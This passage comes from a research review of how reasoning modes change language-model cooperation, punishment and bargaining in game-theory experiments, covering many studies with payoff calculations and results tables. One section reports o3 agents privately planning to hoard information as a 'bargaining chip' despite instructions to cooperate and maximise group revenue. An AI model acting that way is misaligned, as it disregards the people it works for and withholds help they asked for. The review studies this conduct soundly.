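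Qwen's result is good evidence that reasoning alone can make a model switch from cooperating to defecting, and Claude's shows that it doesn't always do so. Both models received the same prompts, so the difference must come from the models. One likely source is how each thinking mode was trained. Developers shape these modes mostly with reinforcement learning, so switching one on adds the kind of deliberation that its developer rewarded. An on-off test measures the effect of that particular mode, and deliberation may have no single effect across models.

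There are two reasons for caution. First, Li and Shirado don't specify which release of Qwen3-30B they ran, so the model might not have had exactly the same weights with thinking on and off. Second, a model with thinking off can still reason in its visible answer. Li and Shirado accepted free text in these tests and had GPT-4o pick out the choice whenever an answer contained more than the option's name. When GPT-4o was itself tested, it took less than two seconds to answer on average, so its answers were probably short, but there is no such figure for Claude or Qwen. If Claude often went through the payoffs in its visible answer, the test compared two forms of reasoning and may have understated the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. Requiring a one-token answer with thinking off, as Akata and colleagues did in their basic set-up, would prevent visible reasoning.

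The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek-V3. It almost always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and contributed in fewer than a quarter of the public goods trials, yet it gave away nearly half of its points in the Dictator Game. It may have reasoned through the first two games in its visible answers, or it may defect in them without deliberating. Either way, V3 was already mostly uncooperative in both, so the three-point drop from V3 to R1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't mean that reasoning has a weak effect.

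### More effort in the same model

If deliberation steadily eroded cooperation, a reasoning model should cooperate less as its effort setting goes up. In the seven-agent public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, o3-mini did the opposite:

| o3-mini's effort | Runs | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 15 or more | Contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
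|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 9.28 | 0% | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| Medium | 5 | 11.07 | 10.7% | 0% | 41.47 |
| High | 1 | 12.57 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 36.95 |

More reasoning effort made both generous contributions and free-riding more common in o3-mini, which the averages don't show. At low effort, nearly all of its contributions were between 6 and 14 tokens. At high effort, only 5 of its 105 contributions fell in that range, while 69 were higher and 31 were lower. All seven agents in the game were copies of the same model reacting to one another.

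The high setting had only one run, so the rise from low to medium is the more reliable result. That rise is modest, a little under two tokens, but it goes against the idea that each increase in deliberation reduces cooperation.

At high effort, o3-mini contributed more to the pool but also spent heavily on punishing, so earnings fell even though contributions make the group richer. With an average contribution of 12.57, each agent should have earned about 47.5 tokens per round before any sanctions. Actual earnings were more than 10 tokens lower, and under the rules only punishment can destroy tokens.

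o3-mini also has no setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-4o's contributions fell mostly within the first five or six written steps. If o3-mini follows the same curve, its low setting is already past the drop, and comparing low effort with high effort would never reveal it. The results for o3-mini are therefore compatible with a large initial effect of reasoning. They count only against a steady decline with more of it.

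### What the prompts add

Prompting GPT-4o to reason keeps the weights fixed, but the new instructions may affect cooperation in their own right.

The form GPT-4o had to fill in may have caused the drop. It had fields for a list of steps and then a conclusion, whereas the baseline accepted plain text. A form with numbered steps resembles an exam question, and a model may respond by giving the textbook answer, which for a public goods game is to contribute nothing. Researchers could test this by reversing the two fields, so that GPT-4o fills in its conclusion before its reasoning. The steps could then no longer influence the choice, because a model's output depends only on the text before it. If contributions still fell, the form would be the cause. Researchers could also have GPT-4o write 15 steps on an unrelated subject before it chooses, to test whether the amount of text matters.

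The second is the step about self-interest. In the preprint, Li and Shirado describe using GPT-4o to split the decision into sub-problems, and the last one in their example is to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". If the model wrote this list first and then worked through it, that line would have worked as an instruction to be selfish. In the published version, they describe it as a step that GPT-4o generated while reasoning. In that case, the step may be how reasoning lowers cooperation, so it isn't a flaw in the experiment.

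The example comes from one trial, and Li and Shirado don't report how many others included a similar step. A direct test would fix the headings in advance and vary only the last one, which could be the player's own points, the group's total or neither. If contributions fell only when the list ended with the player's own points, the drop would come from considering those points and not from reasoning in steps.

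Reflection needs a different control because asking a model to reflect can prompt it to change its answer. Researchers could plant a first answer in the conversation, either to contribute the points (in half of the trials) or to keep them (in the other half), and then ask the model to reflect as usual. A model that changes its answer just because it was asked to reflect would switch equally often in both directions. If reflection favors selfishness, the model would switch from contributing to keeping much more often than the reverse.

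When a prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, reasoning could also lower cooperation because a model that deliberates is likely to follow its instructions more thoroughly. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models a goal, so their studies don't have this problem. It does affect other work, including the long games of Liu and colleagues, where the prompt asked for the highest total payoff and written reasoning lowered cooperation more often than it raised it. Researchers could test for this by running every game with no goal, a selfish goal and a group goal, each with thinking off and on. If thinking lowered cooperation only under the selfish goal, one could conclude that it makes models more obedient rather than more selfish.

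Seemingly minor differences between experiments can matter more than any of this. In Li and Shirado's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma and contributed in all 100 trials of the public goods game. In Affonso's cooperation games, the same model cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, including the first, when it had no history to react to. Affonso used different payoffs, announced the number of rounds, and randomised the options' labels and order, whereas Li and Shirado always listed the cooperative option first. Nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible. The model therefore has no clear default level of cooperation, and any estimate of how far reasoning lowers cooperation depends on which prompt is used as the baseline.

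### Step-by-step prompts across many models

GPT-4o is only one model, and asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't affect all models alike. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials of each game, and repeated the tests on 13 of the models after asking them to reason step by step. It measured how deeply a model appears to reason about the other player, not how much it cooperates.

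Their measure comes from a theory that sorts players into levels. A level-0 player chooses at random. Players at higher levels respond to what those below them would do, with fewer mistakes the higher they are. The share of players at level *k* is

$$f_k = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}$$

where τ is the average level. For each model and game, the researchers looked for the τ that best fits the choices the model made.

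In the baseline version of their mixed-motive game, the type that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the request for steps raised τ in four of the 13 models and lowered it in nine. Some of the changes are tiny, but others are large and go in opposite directions:

| Model | τ, plain prompt | τ, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.40 | 2.82 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.56 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4o | 1.67 | 1.41 |
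| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.37 | 0.15 |
| GLM-4 | 1.39 | 0.07 |

Defecting is the dominant strategy in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, so every player above level 0 leans towards it, and a higher τ goes with more defection. The formula puts 25% of DeepSeek-V3's choices at level 0 with the plain prompt and 6% with the step-by-step one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the share rises from 25% to 86%, which would mean that step-by-step reasoning made its choices nearly random.

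Llama's low score may mean that it became kinder rather than confused. The theory doesn't allow for a player who cooperates more than half the time, so a consistently generous model would get the same τ as one that chooses at random. Jia and colleagues also fit a second number to the same choices, for how strongly the game's payoffs influence the players, so small differences in τ are weak evidence.

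Across all the games, they conclude that step-by-step prompts mainly help models whose reasoning is otherwise shallow, and can distract models that already reason well. This conclusion is about skill, but it makes a uniform effect on cooperation less likely, because a prompt that pushes some models towards the dominant strategy and others away from it can't lower cooperation in all of them.

### Newer models

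Affonso's study compares two models newer than Claude 3.7 with reasoning on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Both differences are well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas, cooperated at a steady, middling rate over the ten rounds.

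These results are some of the best evidence against a general effect of thinking, because Affonso randomised the labels and the order of the options, and each model played many different opponents. But the standard versions also wrote visible text before choosing, so the test measures what a thinking mode adds to a model that may already be reasoning. The rates are also averages over ten games, so a rise in one could cancel a fall in another. Finally, Affonso reports inconsistent totals, with 54,560 trials for one of the study's two parts but only 51,906 overall.

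A test with Gemini 3 Flash suggests why the direction of the effect might vary. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner. Without the score, the eight newer models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the one older model, chose almost at random. With the score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

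The researchers propose a rule that fits much of this behavior. A player considering a switch from strategy *s* to *s′* assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability *b*. Strategy *s* is stable if no switch is worthwhile on that assumption:

$$u(s, s) \geq b\,u(s', s') + (1-b)\,u(s', s)$$

Here *u* is the player's payoff, with its own strategy written first. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, two defectors get 5 points each. A player who switches to cooperating gets 8 points if the partner switches too and 0 if not, which averages 8*b*. Defecting therefore stops being stable once *b* exceeds 62.5%. When *b* is 0, the rule is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium, and only defecting is stable.

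The researchers also varied the effort setting, and the models' choices matched this rule more closely at higher effort. So more deliberation can favor cooperation when the prompt gives the model a premise that implies cooperation. The models still cited their own payoff as a reason to cooperate and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. Not all of them accepted the premise. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and models like it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker whom their own choice couldn't affect.

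The models in that experiment reasoned before choosing, so the results can't show what they would have done without reasoning. Reasoning may have caused the newer models' near-total defection in the plain game, or they may defect that often by default. Each rate also comes from only ten samples.

No known test compares the strongest models of autumn 2026 with thinking on and off, or at different levels of reasoning effort, although one may exist. The similarity experiment included some models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but developers have released stronger ones since. Affonso also tested Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time, but did not test a matching thinking version of either.

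## Whether the lost cooperation was a sound default

Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating altogether in Li and Shirado's dilemmas when its thinking mode was on. One can describe this as losing a valuable habit or as correcting a mistake. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that rational players ought to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they also treat models' defection as a safety concern.

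Defecting can be defended as the correct move in an anonymous game that lasts one round, because it earns a player more whatever the others do, and nobody can retaliate. But groups of players that defect earn little. Groups of o1 earned far less than groups of GPT-4o, so each o1 player was worse off too, even though o1 earns more than GPT-4o at first when the two play together.

Both arguments are correct about a single round. The disagreement is about whether a single round represents the situations in which people will use these systems well. If the players are likely to meet again, a model that defects to maximize its own payoff may do worse than one that cooperates.

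### How likely another round has to be

Let *d* be the probability that each round is followed by another. Suppose the partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. Write *T* for the temptation payoff, *R* for the reward for mutual cooperation and *P* for the payoff when both defect. A player that always cooperates can expect

$$R + dR + d^2R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-d}$$

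while a player that defects from the start gets the temptation once and the lower payoff in every later round:

$$T + \frac{dP}{1-d}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$d \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, a player who defects gains 2 points now and loses 3 in every later round, so *d* has to be at least 2/5. The same formula applies to a public goods game if all the other players stop contributing once anyone keeps their points.

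| Game | All cooperate | Defect alone | All defect | Smallest *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Li and Shirado | 200 | 300 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, four players, Li and Shirado | 200 | 250 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Public goods, seven players, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 32 | 47.4 | 20 | 0.56 |

(The last row leaves out rewards and punishments and assumes that players contribute everything or nothing.)

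These thresholds are low. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, cooperation is already worthwhile when there is a one-in-three chance of another round, which makes the game last 1.5 rounds on average.

The thresholds apply only if the other players respond to a defection, which they may not. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some outcome is better for everyone than a single-round equilibrium, players can sustain it in equilibrium when *d* is high enough. But defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, so a player who is sure that the others will always defect should do the same, however long the game lasts.

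Usually a player can't be sure. Suppose it thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. It could cooperate in the first round and switch to defecting if the partner defects. With the payoffs from Akata and colleagues, this beats always defecting when

$$q\,\frac{5d-2}{1-d} \geq 5(1-q)$$

The left side is the expected gain from a partner who reciprocates, and the right side is the expected first-round loss from one who doesn't. If *d* is 0.6, the player needs to be at least 67% confident that its partner will reciprocate. The threshold falls to 33% at 0.8 and 17% at 0.9. When *d* is high, opening with cooperation is reasonable even if the partner will probably defect.

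### Known and uncertain endings

If the players know which round is the last, *d* is zero in that round, and the argument for defecting extends backwards to every earlier round. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow that argument. The researchers paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone. When the researchers said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 behaved differently, defecting in the last round of every game and never earlier.

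A player can't lose points by defecting in the final round, so the other four models gave up points without any benefit to themselves when they cooperated in it. GPT-5 finished with 32 points against each of them, while they got 27. Two copies of GPT-5 got 28 each, slightly less than the 30 that two unconditional cooperators earn. They would have got 10 each if they had followed the backward argument all the way to round one.

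Models don't always treat the lack of future rounds as a reason to act selfishly. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, a 2024 paper by Lorè and Heydari, GPT-4 played a single round that the prompt described as an exchange between friends. It reasoned that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. That makes sense if the friendship is worth something in itself, but the points alone can't justify it.

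Li and Shirado's prompts describe future interaction only as "uncertain", which leaves *d* unspecified. If a model assumes an even chance of another round, it can justify contributing to the public good, where the threshold is 0.33. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an even chance is exactly the threshold. A model that assumes the game ends after one round should defect in both. Both assumptions are consistent with a correct reading of the payoffs, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o is correcting an error when step-by-step reasoning makes it contribute less, unless we make an assumption about *d*.

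The ten-round experiment is easier to judge, because the prompt stated that the same group would play again. Keeping its points was in an o1 player's self-interest only if its contributions were likely to have little effect on the other players' choices.

### Do models respond to the odds?

A sound default of cooperating should give way when the game is likely to end sooner or when cooperating means giving up more. Pal and colleagues tested both changes. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per question, rather than watching whole games. The answers give a complete strategy, and the researchers can calculate how it would perform against any opponent. They labelled the options L and R and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

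In the basic version, the prompt described the interaction as lasting "several rounds". Four models cooperated in the first round every time, and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 trials. The researchers then replaced that phrase with a probability of stopping after each round, which ranged from 1% to 50%. Claude's and Llama's answers stayed the same at every probability. As the probability rose, Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

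Claude and Llama were not clearly wrong to keep cooperating. With these payoffs, the threshold for *d* is 0.5, so even a 50% chance of stopping is just low enough to sustain cooperation with a grim-trigger partner. Llama played grim trigger at every probability, which was an equilibrium each time.

Claude's strategy for protecting itself was flawed. It defected only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and then it went back to cooperating even if its partner defected again. A partner who always defects against this strategy earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 points per round, the same as always cooperating. But the 5 comes first, so always defecting earns more if there is any chance that the game will stop after each round. If that chance is 50%, the defector can expect 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 for always cooperating, and Claude can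 expect only 0.7 against the defector.

Another test raised the payoffs for defecting. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points, mutual defection earned *x*, and a lone defector earned 10 + *x*, which puts the threshold at *d* = *x*/10. As *x* rose, GPT-5 moved towards always defecting, and Gemini and GPT-4o switched to harsher strategies. Claude kept the same forgiving strategy up to *x* = 9. At that value, a player who always defected against Claude would average 14 points a round, compared with 10 for cooperating, and Claude would average 4.5.

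The two models that adapted best to the stopping probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and Llama are not. This fits the idea that deliberation makes cooperation more sensitive to incentives, but five models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. Their adaptation was also far from perfect, since neither reasoning model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the stopping probabilities.

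An exploitable strategy can still do well if nobody exploits it. In Pal and colleagues' tournaments between the five models' strategies, Claude's came first in 12 of 15, since the other models rarely defected first. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found a similar opening in older models. Under conditions that discourage cooperation, most people always defect, whereas Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 mostly defected but began by cooperating.

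Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always when Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt, which already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. It is hard to argue that this switch reflects a better understanding of the game, because two players who both follow that strategy get 1 point a round instead of 3. Under the same instruction, Llama played grim trigger, which cooperates as long as the other player does.

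### Contributing when it helps nobody

When the multiplier in a public goods game is zero, contributed points disappear, so neither a selfish player nor a generous one has a reason to contribute. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found contributions can stay the same even then. It cites a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, first released as *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024). In the benchmark's main case study, ten copies of GPT-3.5 played for 20 rounds and based their decisions mostly on the outcome of the previous round, not on working out the best strategy. A player like that could easily overlook a change in what the pool returns.

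Huynh and colleagues tested much newer models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. If all six contribute an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group when *p* is above 50%. When *p* is 10%, contributing leaves each player with 20 units instead of an average of 36.

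Groups of six copies of the same model played at 11 levels of risk, and again with different prompts. These are the average contributions per player:

| Risk and prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% combined, original prompt | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 35.1 | 18.4 |
| No risk, original prompt | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 37.4 | 18.0 |
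| No risk, neutral wording | 0.4 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 39.8 | 18.1 |
| No risk, selfish goal | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 4.8 |
| 10% risk, selfish goal | 7.7 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 6.4 |
| 90% risk, selfish goal | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 10.1 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed when there was no disaster to prevent. That prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Telling each model that only its own final payoff mattered had more effect. Claude and Gemini then stopped contributing at zero risk, so they could evidently recognise a pointless contribution. Without a stated goal, they may have assumed that the goal was to reach the target.

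Even with the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini contributed as much at 10% risk as at 90%. This isn't clearly a mistake, since someone who badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. In separate calls, the researchers also asked the models whether paying a full share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers to the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. Similarly, GPT-4 could predict the alternating partner's moves but didn't use its predictions.

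Cooperation that ignores incentives can be very wasteful. Groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target every time, but they contributed far more than it required. Each player kept 5.0 units on average, when the best possible play would have left 25.5. A study that measured only success would rank these groups at the top.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five programs that followed fixed rules. Of 1,000 such games, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all 186 the perfect play was to contribute an equal share. The models could not know that their partners were programs, so some early contributions were reasonable experiments. Contributions after the pool had reached the target, or could no longer reach it, are harder to excuse. With partners who never contributed, Qwen put in 12.1 units after that point and Grok 11.1, while the other three models put in almost nothing.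 Arithmetic errors might explain part of the waste, because the prompt listed past contributions but not the running total.

The experiment didn't vary reasoning. Qwen3-235B has no thinking mode, and the researchers used the non-reasoning version of Grok, but every model could write text before giving its contribution. The flat contributions therefore show how the models play when the prompt doesn't specify their goal, and some models may have deliberated first.

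### When partners change

A player who meets a new partner every round can't punish a partner who exploited it, but it can still have a selfish reason to cooperate if future partners will see its record and treat it accordingly. Tewolde and colleagues compared this setup with repeated play with the same partners, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a Qwen3-30B model, and told each to maximise its own points.

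In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. That includes Gemini without reasoning, so at least one recent model defects under a selfish instruction without deliberating first. (The Qwen model isn't a reasoning model, but the researchers prompted it to reason in steps.) GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. As a result, it earned less on average than it would have if everyone had always defected.

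The researchers then set *d* at 0.8, which is above the threshold in all four games. The highest threshold is 0.625, for the player in the Trust Game who is tempted to defect. On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated, same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with their recent moves visible | 0.32 |
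| New partners each round, with their earlier partners' moves visible too | 0.23 |

The averages for the three longer arrangements have margins of 0.10 to 0.14, so the difference between the last two rows means little. The gap between fixed and changing partners is more substantial, and the models' choices suggest why. When partners changed, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so a selfish player had no reason to build a good record.

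Changing *d* from 0.7 to 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma made no difference with fixed partners, as expected, because these values are all above the 0.5 threshold. With changing partners, however, models did slightly better when *d* was lower, the reverse of what the theory predicts. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports an even weaker response. Its models didn't distinguish between one-shot games in a mixed population and games in a fixed network, where players keep meeting the same neighbours.

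Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. In single-round games, average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. In repeated games with fixed partners, average earnings rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so selfish competition between models doesn't always drive out cooperation. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation of their disaster game and found that the result depended on population size. With only six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay nothing in the last round, often causing the group to miss its target. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini's strategy of paying an equal share when the risk was moderate or high.

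Gemini 3 Flash is the only model here that played both with and without reasoning. In the repeated games it earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without, so reasoning neither ruined its cooperation nor noticeably improved its play.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

All of these games give a selfish player some reason to defect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. The 100 pieces are spread among the agents, and a public directory lists who holds each one. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, so it loses nothing by helping.

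The agents received the instruction "Maximize the system's overall revenue. Cooperate with the other agents to achieve this goal." Each finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. The best policy was to request every missing piece, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they were complete. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks on average.

To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request, and agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit tasks.

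| Tasks completed, as a share of the program's | Normal play | Answers automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the smaller o3-mini. It could do the work, since it did very well when the system answered its requests, but it did very badly when it had to answer requests from others. This can't be a rational response to a dilemma, because withholding a piece saved the agent nothing and went against the instruction to raise the group's revenue.

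The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is not clear-cut. In normal play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and o3 about 60%, but with requests automated, they did almost equally badly. The automated system sends far more requests than the agents might, and o3-mini may have failed to keep up. In normal play, o3 also submitted fewer than half of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, a different failure from withholding.

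o3's private thoughts suggest a motive for not cooperating. The agents recorded such thoughts each round, and 39.3% of o3's contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market and nobody needs to trade. Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, which would stop all sharing if all ten copies did it. These notes may not reflect how a model decides, but here they match what the agents did.

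Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies: stating the best policy in the prompt, paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues along with some public messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts.

| Change in tasks completed | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
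| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

The small private bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what the simple program achieved. The bonus helped o3 more than an explicit instruction to share, although the instruction alone also helped a lot. Claude was already sharing most of what others asked for and gained little from either.

These results don't show that reasoning makes models withhold help, because the researchers compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. Both o3 and o3-mini are reasoning models, and so is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best. The researchers also found no correlation between general capability and performance, but with only eight models, their data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one.

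### What makes a default exploitable

Whether a model's default is sound depends less on how often it cooperates than on what it does after a partner defects. Consider a ten-round game with the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used. Against a partner that always defects, a player that always cooperates gets nothing. A player that cooperates until its partner defects, and defects from then on, gets 45 points, only 5 fewer than if it had defected from the start. Against a grim-trigger partner, which also cooperates until the other player defects, the same strategy earns 80 points, compared with 55 for defecting throughout. GPT-4o behaved roughly like this in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, where it began by contributing and cut back as o1 free-rode. Grok 4.20 kept contributing to a pool that was already full.

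A sound default should also depend on whether cooperating does any good. A player who cares about the group should contribute when others benefit, even if it ends up with less itself, but has no reason to contribute when nobody benefits. A selfish player's cooperation should depend on the chance of another round and end when there is none. An instruction to be selfish shouldn't make a model defect in a long game with partners who reciprocate, as it did with three of the models that Pal and colleagues tested. When helping is free and the instructions ask for it, cooperation doesn't need to depend on any of these conditions, and any drop in helping is a loss.

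Reasoning could therefore improve a model's play while lowering its overall cooperation rate, if it removed only the pointless contributions. To test this, researchers could run a model with thinking off and on in three settings: a pool that returns nothing, a partner who always defects, and a long game with a partner who reciprocates. Cooperating less would be an improvement in the first two settings but a mistake in the third. Some of the data may already exist, since Affonso tested models against 13 fixed strategies, including permanent defection and tit-for-tat, and ran two of the models with thinking off and on. Mistral 7B would also be worth testing, since its training on forward-looking reasoning may have made it easy to exploit.

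## What deliberation does to punishment, forgiveness and bargaining

A player that works out its own payoffs will often keep its points. For the same reason, it may decline to give up points to punish a defector, since punishment doesn't recover the loss. A group of such players could therefore be stingy but peaceful. However, others can safely exploit a player who never punishes.

### Paying to punish

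Li and Shirado ran three punishment games alongside their dilemmas, with 100 trials of each per model.

- **The model is the victim.** Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which doubles on the way. The prompt says that the model gave and its partner didn't, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner, or do nothing.
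- **The model is a bystander.** Player B has taken points from player C, which cost C 50 and earned B 30. The model can spend 6 points to take 30 from B.
- **The ultimatum game.** The partner proposes a division of 100 points, and the model states the lowest offer it would accept. If the offer is lower than that, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer is a form of punishment, because the model gives up a small share to deprive the partner of a large one.

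| Model | Punishes as victim (of 100) | Punishes as bystander (of 100) | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 10.0% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 21.9% |

o1 scores lower than GPT-4o on all three measures, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The drop from 98 to 59 is far too large to be chance. The drop from 13 to 4 is probably real (exact test, P ≈ 0.04), though GPT-4o punished on its own behalf so rarely that the number could not fall by much. The difference in the ultimatum game could well be chance (P = 0.083).

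As the victim, GPT-4o chose not to punish in 87 of 100 trials, even though punishing was always "Option A". This eases the earlier doubt about its cooperation, because it shows that GPT-4o doesn't simply pick the first option.

Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping other players and from enforcing norms on their behalf, rather than acting with hostility towards them. The OpenAI and Google pairs fit that description, but DeepSeek's does not. R1 demanded more than twice as much as V3 in the ultimatum game and punished every time as a bystander. Turning on thinking shifted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same directions. Across the four pairs, the reasoning version cooperated less in all 12 comparisons but punished less in only eight.

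All four reasoning versions punished less often as the victim, which is the most consistent result. A player that cares only about its own points would also punish less, but it would accept almost any offer in the ultimatum game, and R1 did not. R1 gave away 27.6% of its points in the dictator game and its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was 21.9%, so it may be applying a similar standard to itself and to its partner. By contrast, GPT-4o gave away half of its points in the dictator game but would accept a tenth in the ultimatum game.

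A selfish player should never punish in a single round. If the players may meet again, spending 6 points on a fine could be worthwhile, because a gift from the partner is worth 100. Let *d* be the chance of another round and *r* the amount by which the fine raises the chance of a gift in that round. Punishing then raises the player's expected score when 100*dr* is greater than 6. If *d* is 0.5, the fine has to raise the chance of a gift by more than 12 percentage points. However, a purely selfish partner wouldn't change its behavior, because withholding the gift saves it 50 points and the fine takes only 30.

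In the bystander game, the fine takes exactly what B gained, so a thief who expected the fine would have no reason to steal. But the bystander pays for the punishment, and C gets the benefit. Punishment is therefore also a social dilemma, since everyone is better off if somebody punishes but each player would rather leave it to someone else. When o1 punishes less often in this game, it is again contributing less.

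### Ratios and rates

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their seven-agent game with optional sanctions, the ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.00 for GPT-4o, but 0.60 for o1-mini and 0.88 for o3-mini at high effort. For people in the 2006 experiment, it was 1.66. By this measure, most of the reasoning models look more punitive than most of the standard ones.

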